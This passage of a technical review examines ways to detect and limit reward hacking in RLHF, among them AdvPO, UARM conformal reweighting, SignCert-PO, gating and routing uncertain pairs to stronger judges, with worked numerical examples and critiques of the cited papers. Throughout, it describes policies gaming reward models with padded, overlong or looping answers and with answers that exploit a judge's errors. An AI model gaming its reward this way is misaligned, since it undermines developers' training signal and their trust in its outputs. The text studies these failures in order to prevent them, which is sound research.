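The conclusion of the paper's later version includes a new claim that Laplace-LoRA achieved the highest gold reward in reinforcement learning without a KL penalty. The results section reports only best-of-n tests, so it doesn't support this claim. The paper's one reinforcement-learning curve illustrates overoptimization, and the details of the reinforcement learning promised in the appendix are missing. The evidence therefore covers selection among answers from a fixed policy, but not a policy that can adapt to the penalty.

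Both experiments used models that are tiny by current standards and gold models trained on a single dataset, so the experiments are best read as early demonstrations that disagreement or posterior variance can help identify overrated answers.

### Choosing the coefficient

Tying λ to β through the formula λ = 1/(2β) gives values far from those that worked, although it removes the need to tune λ separately. In a reinforcement-learning run with β = 0.01, the formula gives λ = 50, which is 500 times the value of 0.1 that Coste and colleagues used.

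With realistic error bars, the larger value would penalize ordinary answers too heavily. A typical lead has a standard deviation of about 0.57 points when the reward model has 4,096 features and 62,000 training comparisons (see the section on alarms). At β = 0.05, the Gaussian penalty is 0.57²/0.1, or 3.2 points, so an ordinary answer would need a lead of more than three points to offset it.

This number comes from a part of the posterior that nobody can check. For a Gaussian, the adversary's distribution Q* is the original shifted down by σ/β standard deviations, which is 11 here. A Laplace approximation may be reasonable within two or three standard deviations of the mean, but there is no reason to trust it at 11.

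Hahami and colleagues acknowledge that the coefficient on the adversary's penalty need not equal the KL coefficient, and suggest that a freely chosen λ may compensate for poorly calibrated error bars. It probably can, but then the formula gives only the variance penalty's shape, and its size has to be set by experiment. The size is also very sensitive to calibration, since error bars that are twice too wide make the penalty four times too large. In the Laplace section, changing the prior precision from 0.1 to 10 barely altered the error bar on a familiar answer, but it would change the variance penalty on an answer in the unseen style about ninetyfold.

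### Pessimism about the whole policy

Subtracting an error bar from every answer's reward assumes the worst about each answer separately, and these assumptions can contradict each other. Suppose one answer has two units of an unfamiliar feature and another has minus two. If the feature's true weight is lower than estimated, the reward model overrates the first answer and underrates the second. If the weight is higher, the reverse is true, so the model can't be overrating both.

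Zhang and colleagues avoid this with a method called AdvPO, in which the adversary must choose one set of last-layer weights for all the answers. Let g be the average feature vector of the policy's answers minus the average for a set of reference answers, such as those that annotators preferred. The matrix M summarizes the reward model's training answers, as in the error bar described earlier, and b limits how far the weights can move. The adversary's best choice lowers the policy's average lead over the reference answers by

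b√(gᵀM⁻¹g),

and each answer with feature vector z loses b zᵀM⁻¹g/√(gᵀM⁻¹g).

The length of the average of several vectors is never more than their average length, so the total penalty is never larger than the average of separate penalties with the same b. Zhang and colleagues prove a version of this result and conclude that AdvPO is less conservative. The penalty is largest when many answers move in the same unfamiliar direction, which reasonably describes drift. Because the reference answers are fixed, the penalty also detects changes that every new answer shares.

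However, AdvPO protects less against rare exploits than penalizing each answer separately would. Suppose that all the policy's answers have moved one unit away from the reference answers in one direction, measured on the scale of M with b = 1, and that 1% of them also have an unfamiliar quirk of size 3 in a second direction. Separate penalties would be 3.16 for answers with the quirk and 1 for the others. AdvPO uses the average shift across all answers, which is 1 in the first direction and 0.03 in the second. Its penalties are therefore 1.09 and 1.00, so the quirk adds little to an answer's penalty until it becomes common.

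Zhang and colleagues tested AdvPO on 7-billion-parameter models, with reward models trained on human comparisons. GPT-4 judged each pair of answers in both orders, and three people settled the cases where its verdicts conflicted or were ties. The table shows how often AdvPO's answer won and lost; the rest were ties.

| AdvPO against | Assistant dialogue | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 31% won, 20% lost | 75% won, 18% lost |
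| The same, with reference answers | 35.5% won, 25% lost | 55% won, 39% lost |
| Same error bar, subtracted answer by answer | 36% won, 24.5% lost | 67% won, 30% lost |
| Three-member ensemble, subtracted answer by answer | 43% won, 30.5% lost | 77% won, 20% lost |
| AdvPO without reference answers | 36.5% won, 30.5% lost | 74% won, 17% lost |

AdvPO won every comparison, but the reference answers account for much of its success on summaries. Its margin over ordinary training fell from 57 percentage points to 16 when ordinary training used the same reference answers. With only 100 test prompts, the 16-point margin has a standard error of almost 10 points.

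The team also chose checkpoints differently for each method. For ordinary training, they kept the checkpoint with the highest reward on validation prompts, which can favour an overoptimized one. For AdvPO, they required a high reward without a continuous rise in uncertainty. Some of AdvPO's advantage may therefore come from using uncertainty to decide when to stop, which a developer could do without changing the reward.

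### A reward model that outputs its own variance

The methods so far get their error bars from a posterior over weights. Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, trained a network to output a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each answer's score. The probability that the first of two answers wins is then

P = E[sigmoid(d)], where d is Gaussian with mean μ₁ − μ₂ and variance σ₁² + σ₂².

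A smaller variance raises the probability of the annotator's choice when the model ranks a training pair correctly, and a larger variance raises it when the model ranks the pair wrongly. The network should therefore learn large variances for the kinds of answers it often misjudges in training. For unfamiliar answers, the variance is only an extrapolation, as with the learned variances discussed earlier.

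The code in the paper's appendix doesn't match this derivation. It averages −log sigmoid(d) over random draws of d, whereas the derivation averages sigmoid(d) first and then takes the logarithm. The function −log sigmoid(d) is convex, so extra variance always increases its average. Training with the printed code would push every standard deviation towards zero, whether or not the model ranked the pair correctly.

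The penalty depends on how much an answer's score distribution overlaps with those of up to 10,000 recent answers, rather than directly on σ, on the reasoning that a heavily overlapping score is hard to rank. But overlap also falls when a score is unusually high, so an overrated answer that stands out from the rest would receive a smaller penalty than an ordinary one. Suppose all the distributions have a standard deviation of 1 and the recent answers all have a mean of 0. A new answer with a mean of 0 has an overlap of 1, and one with a mean of 4 has an overlap of 0.14. With the penalty weight of 10 in the printed code, the first answer loses 10 points and the second loses 1.4.

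Even so, the method did well in reinforcement learning. Sun and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter policy and tracked it with a second reward model, trained on the other half of the comparisons. When the policy was trained on an ordinary reward model, the second model's scores began to fall after about 1,500 steps. With the new model and penalty, they began to fall after about 3,000. The policy trained on the ordinary reward model lectured people who asked how much alcohol they could drink per day, while the other policy answered the question.

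A penalty weight of zero gave only a slight improvement over the ordinary reward model, and a weight of 100 prevented the policy from learning a stable strategy. The second reward model is a weak measure of true quality because it learned from the same kind of data as the first and may share its errors. The experiment shows that the penalty delayed the failures on which the two models differed, but it does not show that the penalty worked by measuring missing data.

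### How group standardization spreads an error

The effect of an unreliable score also depends on the training algorithm. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) divides the group-based advantages described earlier by the standard deviation of the group's scores.

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with four answers to a request for a brief, practical tip. A concise, useful answer scores 8, and a long answer full of bold text and repeated buzzwords scores 20. The group's average is 9, so the useful answer gets an advantage of −0.15 and the padded one gets +1.66. Training therefore discourages the useful answer. Without the padded answer, the group's average would have been 5.3, and the useful answer would have been well above it.

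Dividing by the standard deviation limits the outlier's advantage. In a group of four, no advantage can exceed √3, or 1.73, so raising the padded answer's score from 20 to 200 would hardly change its advantage. It would affect the other answers' advantages more, and the useful one's would fall to about −0.55.

Standardization amplifies errors most when the scores are nearly equal. If four answers score 5.00, 5.01, 5.02 and 5.03, their advantages are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. A difference of 0.03 points, far smaller than any realistic error bar, influences training as much as a difference of several points in another group.

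### Reweighting advantages with conformal intervals

Pan and colleagues' method, UARM, gives uncertain answers less weight in the group. Its reward model learns from numerical ratings instead of comparisons and predicts a set of quantiles, such as the rating below which 10% of raters would score an answer. UARM then applies conformal prediction, which uses held-out data to adjust intervals so that they contain the true value a chosen share of the time.

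The quantiles divide the rating scale into bins, and the interval for an answer is the narrowest run of m adjacent bins. For each answer in a calibration set, the team finds the smallest m whose interval contains the actual rating. With 999 calibration answers and a target of 90%, they use the 900th smallest of these values as m for all future answers. If a new answer is exchangeable with the calibration answers, meaning that shuffling them all together would not change any probabilities, the smallest m that works for it is equally likely to have any of the 1,000 possible ranks. Its interval therefore contains its rating at least 90% of the time, even if the quantiles are poor.

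During training, UARM converts the width of each interval into a noise variance vᵢ. It subtracts the group's average noise from the variance of its scores to estimate the real variation in quality, S, and sets the advantage to

S/(S + vᵢ) × (rᵢ − μ)/√S,

where rᵢ is the answer's score and μ is the group's average.

In the example, the scores have a variance of about 44. Suppose the noise variance is 100 for the padded answer and 1 for each of the others. Subtracting the average noise variance of 25.75 leaves S = 18.25. The padded answer's advantage drops from 1.66 to 0.40, as intended. But the useful answer's advantage also falls, from −0.15 to −0.22, because the method still subtracts the unweighted average score, which the padded answer has pulled up. Weighting each score by 1/(S + vᵢ) would lower the average to 6.1 and put the useful answer above it.

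UARM fixes the problem of near-ties. When the noise is larger than the variation in scores, S falls to almost zero and the whole group has little effect on training. But the same rule can discard good information. If the padded answer's noise variance were 200, the average noise would exceed 44 and all four advantages would nearly vanish, including those of the reliably scored answers. The published formula makes this more likely because it makes the noise variances four times too large. It divides the full width of a 90% interval by 1.645 to get a standard deviation, but a Gaussian 90% interval is 3.29 standard deviations wide.

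### Why drift breaks the conformal guarantee

The 90% guarantee requires new answers to be exchangeable with the calibration answers. Pan and colleagues take their calibration set from the reward model's training data, which the policy did not write, so this condition may fail even before policy training starts. Calibrating on rated answers from the reference policy would satisfy it, but only until the policy changes.

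The guarantee also holds only on average over all answers. Suppose 1% of the calibration answers have an odd form for which the intervals never contain the true rating. Overall coverage still reaches 90% if coverage on the other 99% is 90.9%. If the policy then learns to use the odd form half the time, coverage falls to about 45%, and the calibration procedure does not detect the drop.

Pan and colleagues also prove that coverage approaches 90% for individual answers as the calibration set grows. The proof assumes that the learned quantiles become accurate and that new answers come from the same distribution as the calibration set. It also allows coverage to fail on a set of answers whose total probability under the calibration distribution shrinks to zero. A policy in training can make those answers common, and training rewards it for doing so if their scores are too high.

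Quantile intervals measure how much ratings vary among similar answers, which is mainly aleatoric uncertainty. They should be wide for an answer that raters disagree on, but they may be narrow for an answer unlike anything in the data.

The experiments don't settle these doubts, because they involve no reinforcement learning. Pan and colleagues ranked the answers in three fixed datasets by uncertainty and measured the reward model's error on the most certain half. On one of them, UltraFeedback, the mean squared error was 0.383, compared with 0.403 for the best competing method and 1.481 for an ordinary model on a random half. This is good evidence that the intervals identify predictable ratings on familiar data. They also claim in the abstract that UARM reduces reward hacking, but they don't measure that in any experiment. They list evaluation in online training as future work and acknowledge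 that severe drift could make the intervals unreliable.

Some conformal methods handle shifted data. One weights each calibration answer by the ratio of its new probability to its old one. This restores the guarantee if the ratios are correct, but it fails for answers that could not have appeared in the calibration set. Another widens the intervals whenever they miss too often, which requires fresh ratings of the policy's answers throughout training.

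### Penalizing the advantage instead of the score

Ono and colleagues avoid the need for a calibration set. Their method, SignCert-PO, measures how far the weights of the reward model's last layer would have to move before an answer's advantage changed sign. For an answer with feature vector z and advantage A, in a group whose average feature vector is z̄, that distance is

Δ = |A|/‖z − z̄‖.

The method multiplies the advantage by 1 − ε/Δ, where ε sets the strength of the penalty. This moves each advantage towards zero by ε‖z − z̄‖, and past zero if Δ is smaller than ε. For example, with ε = 0.4, a below-average answer with A = −0.5 and a feature distance ‖z − z̄‖ of 2 gets a new advantage of +0.3, so training encourages it.

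The pessimistic reward always counts uncertainty against an answer, whereas SignCert-PO also counts it in favor of an unfamiliar answer when the score is low. SignCert-PO sets ε from the distribution of Δ in each batch, so it reverses the updates for a preset share of answers whether or not the policy has drifted. It has no access to the reward model's training data, so it has to use ordinary distance, which has the weakness described in the section on alarms.

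In tests against gold reward models, SignCert-PO had the highest win rate in most settings, ahead of AdvPO and of ensembles with a variance penalty. This suggests that a correction may be useful even without an accurate posterior.

### What pessimism gives up

Any rule that lowers uncertain rewards also lowers the rewards of good but unfamiliar answers. In the worked example from the Laplace section, two equally good answers, one in a familiar style and one in an unseen style, each led a worse answer by 0.95 points. At β = 1, the Gaussian penalty reduces the familiar answer's lead to 0.93 and puts the unseen-style answer 1.07 points behind the worse one. Training would then favour the worse answer over the good one in the unseen style.

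This matters little if a developer wants a summarizer to stay close to a proven style. It matters more if the developer hopes reinforcement learning will discover better ways to answer, because those answers are likely to be unfamiliar at first.

Zhang and colleagues faced this trade-off when they tuned b. A small value leaves the true weights outside the adversary's range, and a large one makes the policy too cautious to improve. They tried four settings of b² and looked for one that kept uncertainty stable late in training and reached a high validation reward. That reward came from the same reward model whose errors the penalty was meant to limit. Choosing the setting by true quality would require gold labels for the policy's answers. A developer would also need those labels to find errors that every ensemble member shares, which no variance penalty can detect.

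The suppression of new answers can also sustain itself. A policy that earns less for an unfamiliar style will use it less, so annotators see fewer examples and the uncertainty remains. The 100 extra comparisons described in the Laplace section would cut the penalty on the new answer from 2.0 points to 0.12.

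## Gating: discarding, rerouting or relabelling uncertain answers

A penalty lowers an uncertain score but still trains on it. A gate withholds the score when its uncertainty passes a threshold, which a developer can set from reference answers in the same way as for an alarm. There are four things to do with an answer, or a run, that fails the test:

| Response | What the rule needs | What it does above the threshold | How it tends to fail |
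|---|---|---|---|
| Drop | An error bar | Leaves the answer out of the update | Training concentrates on what the reward model already knows |
| Reroute | An error bar and a stronger judge | Replaces the reward model's verdict with the judge's | The judge is wrong on the same answers |
| Relabel | An error bar and an annotator | Adds a new comparison and updates the reward model | The selection rule overlooks the overrated answers |
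| Stop | The share of uncertain answers, or an outside test | Ends training and returns to an earlier checkpoint | The signal comes late or never comes |

### Dropping answers

Training does not directly encourage or discourage a dropped answer. If 5% of the policy's answers have an odd format and the gate drops them all, the share should stay near 5% unless updates on other answers change it.

In group-based training, the developer has to drop an uncertain answer before computing the group's average. In the earlier GRPO example, a padded answer raised the group's average from 5.3 to 9, above a useful answer's score of 8. If the developer drops the padded answer after averaging, the useful answer is still one point below the average, so training discourages it. Dropping the padded answer first puts the useful answer 2.7 points above the average. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for training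 a language model, drops coding attempts before averaging if they failed because the test machine crashed.

Dropping uncertain answers also changes what the policy is trained on. Suppose half the prompts are in a language that is rare in the reward model's training data, and the gate drops 60% of answers to those prompts but only 2% of the others. That language then supplies 29% of the remaining answers instead of 50%, so the policy gets less training in the area where the reward model most needs new data.

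Some filters use the score itself instead of an error bar. In *Policy Filtration for RLHF to Mitigate Noise in Reward Models*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2024) found that a reward model for code was more reliable when its scores were high or low than when they were moderate. Their method ranks several answers to each prompt by score and trains on only some of them. To choose a filter, they grouped answers with similar scores and computed R², the share of the variation in actual correctness that a linear fit to the score explains.

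| Answers kept | R², initial policy | R² if errors are the same size at every score |
|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring only | 0.454 | 0.31 |
| All | 0.886 | 0.50 |
| Half highest-scoring, half random others | 0.922 | 0.53 |
| Half highest-scoring, half lowest-scoring | 0.952 | 0.64 |

The last column is calculated for five answers per prompt, with each score equal to the true quality plus an independent error of the same variance. Its values are lower because they are for single answers instead of group averages, but the order is the same. R² rises whenever a filter widens the range of scores, so the measured ranking does not show that extreme scores are more accurate.

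The filter can still help, because a reward model is more likely to rank two answers correctly when their scores are far apart. It reportedly improved results by 7.9% and 10.0% on two sets of programming problems and by 0.7% on a third. But every filter in the table keeps the highest-scoring answer, which is also the one most likely to be overrated. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) lists several other filters with the same weakness, which select by the gap between two scores or by score and length.

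### Restricting the prompts

A developer can also gate prompts before the policy answers them. *Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes how Nvidia trained models of 8 and 14 billion parameters in a sequence of reinforcement-learning stages, starting with RLHF. Prompts unlike those in the reward model's comparison data often made training unstable or caused it to collapse. The team therefore used only prompts from that data, and removed those about mathematics and competitive programming, where later stages could check answers automatically. In an early experiment, leaving the mathematics prompts in lowered the score on a competition-mathematics benchmark by 2%.

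The policy still improved on the subjects excluded by the restriction. After RLHF, its scores on a programming benchmark rose by 9 to 11 points, which the team attributes partly to shorter and less repetitive reasoning.

However, a reward model can score answers unreliably even when the prompt is familiar. The same stage lowered the models' scores on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, by 12 to 21 points. Wang and colleagues explain that the reward model favoured qualities people like even when these conflicted with strict constraints. The next stage corrected this by using a program to check the constraints. For models that always reason before answering, an answer that failed the check got a reward of 0, while one that passed got 1 plus a number between 0 and 1 based on the reward model's score. A high score from the reward model therefore could not make up for breaking an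 instruction.

*Rufus-Air* reports a similar experience with an open 8-billion-parameter reward model. Training on an unfiltered set of 112,000 prompts harmed coding and instruction following, so the team kept only the 76,000 prompts whose stored answers were not empty or otherwise defective. They also excluded prompts that involved tools or complex instructions, as well as a more varied set called HelpSteer3, because the reward model could not score answers to either group consistently. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) does use HelpSteer3 prompts, but its judge has 235 billion parameters and was trained using the HelpSteer3 framework. Whether a prompt is safe to use therefore depends on the reward model as well as the prompt.

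*Rufus-Air* runs RLHF last so that the policy spends less time training against a reward it can exploit. *Nemotron-Cascade* runs it first, and its later stages can correct some of the harm. Both teams chose their prompts by source, subject and trial runs. An error bar might automate that choice, but neither team tested one.

### Sending uncertain pairs to a stronger judge

Xu and colleagues built a router that uses a small reward model for most comparisons and DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, for the uncertain ones. The reward model reads both answers together, so they trained it on each pair in both orders to keep it from favouring whichever answer came first.

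The network, with the spectral normalization described earlier, turns the whole input into a vector h. The last layer then approximates a Gaussian process with N random features:

φ(h) = √(2a/N) cos(Wh + b), g = vᵀφ(h).

W and b are random numbers that stay fixed, a sets the scale, v holds the trained weights, and g is the predicted lead of one answer over the other. The purpose of the cosines is to make similarity depend on distance. For large N,

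φ(h)ᵀφ(h′) ≈ a·exp(−‖h − h′‖²/2),

so the similarity is 61% of its maximum when two inputs are one unit apart and 1% when they are three units apart.

After training, one more pass over the data gives the posterior covariance V of the weights v:

V⁻¹ = τI + Σ p(1 − p)φφᵀ,

where p is the predicted preference probability for each training pair and τ is the prior precision. This is a last-layer Laplace approximation with new features. The uncertainty of a pair is

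u = √(1 + cφᵀVφ),

where c is a scaling constant. The model divides the lead by u, so a lead of 2 with u = 1.4 becomes 1.43, and the preference probability falls from 88% to 81%.

The cosines also avoid the linear head's problem with extremely long answers. Cosine features are bounded, so the lead cannot keep growing. Far from all the training pairs, u approaches the maximum that the prior allows. This still depends on h changing when the answer becomes unusual.

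If u is at or below the threshold, the router uses the reward model's lead. Otherwise, it asks the judge which answer is better. It converts a win into a preference probability of 1 − ε, where ε is a small number, a loss into ε and a tie into 50%, then turns these into leads. With K answers to a prompt, the advantage of answer i is its average lead over the others:

Aᵢ = (1/(K−1)) Σ d(i,j), summed over j ≠ i,

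where d(i,j) comes from the reward model or the judge.

Suppose an answer leads its three rivals by 3, 2.5 and 2 points, giving it an advantage of 2.5. With ε = 0.01, any loss, narrow or decisive, counts as −4.6 points. If all three pairs go to the judge and the answer loses each time, its advantage becomes −4.6. If only the first pair goes to the judge, the advantage is about zero, because the other two overestimates remain. Lowering ε to 0.001 makes each loss count as −6.9.

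Xu and colleagues trained the reward model on only 6,766 comparisons, using an 8-billion-parameter language model. The table shows its accuracy on RM-Bench, which tests whether reward models detect small differences in content and whether style biases their scores.

| Pairs sent to the judge | Most uncertain pairs | Same number of random pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
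| 26.7% | 76.6% | 73.5% |
| 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% |
| All | 88.1% | 88.1% |

Sending the most uncertain 44% of pairs gave 69% of the improvement from sending them all. The judge took longer on uncertain pairs, so the evaluation took 3,007 seconds, compared with 2,615 for random pairs. Evaluating all pairs took 5,642 seconds.

Mathematics and code accounted for 86% of that improvement. The judge was about 35 points more accurate than the reward model on those subjects, so some of the router's advantage may come from recognizing the subject. The paper does not test the simpler rule of sending every mathematics and code pair to the judge.

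The router helped less when style misled the reward model. On RM-Bench's easy pairs, it achieved 94% of the available improvement with 44% of the calls. On the hard pairs, where the reward model alone did worse than chance, it achieved 60%. After routing, 18.1% of all verdicts were wrong, compared with 11.9% if the judge had decided every pair. Roughly 11% to 32% of the confident verdicts, those below the threshold, must have been wrong, depending on how many of the judge's errors fell among the routed pairs.

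The gains were smaller when the team trained policies, with four answers to each of about 20,000 prompts. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult open-ended requests, the win rate was 24.5% before training and 28.1% after training without a judge. Sending the most uncertain 18% of pairs to the judge raised it to 29.8%, compared with 28.5% for random routing at about the same rate. Randomly routing 6% of pairs gave 26.5%, lower than using no judge, even though the judge is much more accurate than the reward model. Either results may vary by a point or two between runs, or mixing the judge's large fixed leads with the reward model's smaller ones may hurt somewhat. Either way, the 1.3-point advantage over random routing is weak evidence that routing by uncertainty helps.

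A threshold also doesn't carry over from a benchmark to a training run. The value that sent 44% of RM-Bench pairs to the judge sent only 9% of the policy's pairs. If the policy drifts, a fixed threshold will send more pairs to the judge. Fixing the number of judge calls controls the cost, but it raises the threshold just when more answers need checking.

Routing improves accuracy only if the judge is more accurate than the reward model on the pairs it receives, which Xu and colleagues assume. A judge with higher overall accuracy may still do worse on those pairs. On RewardBench's safety questions, sending the judge the most uncertain 42.5% of pairs gave 90.0% accuracy, while sending it random pairs gave 91.6%. During training, the policy can also learn to exploit the judge's errors on routed pairs, including errors the judge shares with the reward model.

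*Nemotron-Cascade 2* avoids the routing decision by sending every pair of answers to its large judge. This removes the risk that a confident mistake bypasses the judge, but it doesn't help in cases the judge itself gets wrong. It would also require 28 comparisons for eight answers to one prompt.

### Collecting labels where they are needed

A judge's verdict corrects one policy update, but adding a reliable label to the reward model's training data can also correct later updates, and so extend the region of competence.

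Cercola and colleagues use a Laplace posterior to decide which two answers to compare. For each prompt, their method draws a score for every candidate from the posterior and takes the highest-scoring candidate as the first answer. It then chooses a rival using a weighted sum of two standardized quantities. One, with weight α, favours strong rivals, and the other, with weight 1 − α, favours rivals whose probability of losing to the first answer is most uncertain. The first answer is always one that optimization would probably select, so the labelled pairs should include some overrated answers.

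They tested the rule on a language model with 70 million parameters, using another reward model in place of human annotators. After 1,400 comparisons, the new reward model was 57.7% to 59.7% accurate, depending on α, compared with 56.1% when the pairs were chosen at random. In a single run with 3,500 comparisons, the best setting reached 63.5% and random selection 54.9%. That setting, α = 1, ignores uncertainty when choosing the rival, so the gain may come mostly from comparing strong answers. Random selection also did worse with more data, which suggests considerable noise. Gleave and Irving found no benefit from selecting comparisons by ensemble variance.

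*Outlier-Aware Preference Optimization for Large Language Models* (Srivastava, Nalli and colleagues, 2025) uses an energy score to find answers that the reward model may have misjudged. The method sends those answers to an oracle, a trusted source of labels, and updates both the policy and the reward model. The paper reports better results for both on standard benchmarks.

The version of the energy score that LeVine and colleagues adapted for reward models falls as the reward model's scores rise, so it would select the wrong pairs in a drifting run. The looping answer about companies, which scored 7.1, has an energy of −7.1 when paired with an answer that scores 1, while two ordinary answers with scores of 0 have an energy of −0.7. The ordinary pair would go to the oracle instead of the pair with the looping answer.

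*MiniMax-M1* (2025), a report on a reasoning model from the company MiniMax, describes a simpler trigger. The team's judge preferred long answers, and more varied training data and adversarial examples often failed to stop the policy from exploiting this. The team therefore monitored the policy for answers that grew longer without really improving, and recalibrated the judge as soon as they saw this happening. This monitoring works for a known bias, whereas an error bar might reveal one that nobody has thought to monitor.

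### Reweighting the old comparisons

New labels take time and money. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reuses the old ones, giving more weight to comparisons between answers that the current policy is likely to write. If π₁ is the policy that wrote the training answers and πᵢ is the current one, the weight of a comparison is

w = πᵢ(y_w|x)πᵢ(y_l|x) / (π₁(y_w|x)π₁(y_l|x)).

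Multiplying each comparison's loss by w gives an unbiased estimate of the reward model's loss on the current policy's answers. Training on this weighted loss means that a reward model too simple to be right everywhere can at least fit those answers, which more data from the old policy would not achieve. In a two-dimensional toy problem, retraining with these weights let the policy keep improving after ordinary training had stalled.

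The method needs overlap between the policies. A language model gives every possible answer some probability, so the overlap exists in theory, but a finite dataset can miss rare answers. In the earlier example, the policy gives 5% of its answers in a form that the reference policy produces once in a million. A dataset the size of the team's, about 280,000 comparisons, would more likely than not contain no such answer, so there would be nothing to reweight. If one did appear, it would count as much as about 50,000 ordinary comparisons, so a mistaken label on it could badly distort the reward model.

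Overlap also fails gradually, even when no rare form is involved. The effective number of comparisons is about n/(1 + χ²), where χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the new and old distributions of answer pairs. Suppose the log-probability of each word changes between the policies by an independent, normally distributed amount with a standard deviation of 0.3. For two 50-word answers, the logarithm of w then has a variance of 100 × 0.3² = 9, and 1 + χ² is e⁹, or about 8,100. The effective number of comparisons would fall from 280,000 to about 35. The paper's error bound also grows in proportion to the largest weight.

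To avoid this, the team raised the weights to the power 0.001 in their language-model experiments. A weight of one million becomes 1.014, so the retrained reward model saw almost the same data as before. They also changed the KL penalty after each stage to measure distance from the latest policy instead of the original one. An ablation on summaries suggests that this second change did most of the work:

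| Training method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 59.6% |
| Same reward model, moving KL reference | 67.5% |
| Reweighted reward model, two stages | 68.6% |
| Reweighted reward model, three stages | 71.7% |

Each result comes from one random seed, and in the main experiment the standard deviation between seeds was 1.7 to 2.9 points. The full method beats ordinary training, but these results are weak evidence on whether reweighting restores a reward model's accuracy after drift.

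The team also found that retraining the reward model less often worked better. They suspect that each change made the value network, which predicts future rewards, temporarily inaccurate. A developer who updates the reward model after every alarm could have the same problem, unless they use GRPO, which has no value network.

### Stopping the run

Stopping training limits the damage even when nobody knows how to correct the reward. If a CUSUM test raises an alarm, the last step at which its running total was zero is a reasonable estimate of when the drift began, and the developer can return to a checkpoint saved before then. But stopping ends useful learning on other kinds of prompts.

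When to stop training can matter more than which judge to use. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) describes training 4-billion-parameter policies against judges of the same size that reason before giving a verdict. With a judge trained for the task, the policy's gold rating peaked at 803, then fell to 501 by step 460. With an untrained judge, the peak was lower, but the rating at step 460 was 542. A developer who could stop near the peak would therefore do better with the trained judge, and one who ran all 460 steps would do better with the untrained one.

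The reward model's score cannot show when true quality peaks, because the score keeps rising. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that reward hacking against a helpfulness reward model led to worse performance on complex reasoning. Tests with answer keys can therefore help decide when to stop training, even when the training prompts are open-ended. In its RLHF stage, *Rufus-Air* tracked the reward on new prompts, but that reward came from the same reward model. Its separate benchmarks moved by at most 1.3 points, which is better evidence that the policy had not lost other skills. Such tests can miss a decline in qualities they don't measure, such as tact or honesty, and an uncertainty alarm could help detect it.

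### Gates compared with penalties

Like the alarm that counts uncertain answers, a gate only needs the error bars to be ranked correctly. It is therefore safer than a variance penalty when a developer trusts their ranking but not their scale.

The disadvantage of a gate is that it treats similar answers very differently on either side of its threshold. Take two answers that both score 5, with error bars of 1.9 and 2.1. Subtracting half the variance gives them similar rewards of 3.2 and 2.8. A gate with a threshold of 2.0 gives the first its full 5 points and withholds the second's reward. A policy can then earn full reward for overrated answers whose error bars fall just below the threshold. Pan and colleagues' reweighting is a compromise, because it shrinks an answer's influence smoothly towards zero as its noise grows.

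Like a penalty, a gate can make overrated answers with low estimated uncertainty more common. Suppose it drops 90% of the answers in some overrated style. The other 10% still receive inflated rewards, so training favours whatever distinguishes them from the dropped answers. The share of flagged answers may then fall while the overrated style spreads.

Sending a random sample of confident pairs to the judge would help reveal this. In the training run that used the judge for 18% of pairs, about 95,000 pairs stayed below the threshold. Checking 2% of them would take about 1,900 more judge calls. If the judge disagreed with the reward model on 20% of the pairs, the estimated rate would have a standard error of about one percentage point. People would have to check some of the same pairs, since the judge and the reward model may agree on a wrong verdict.
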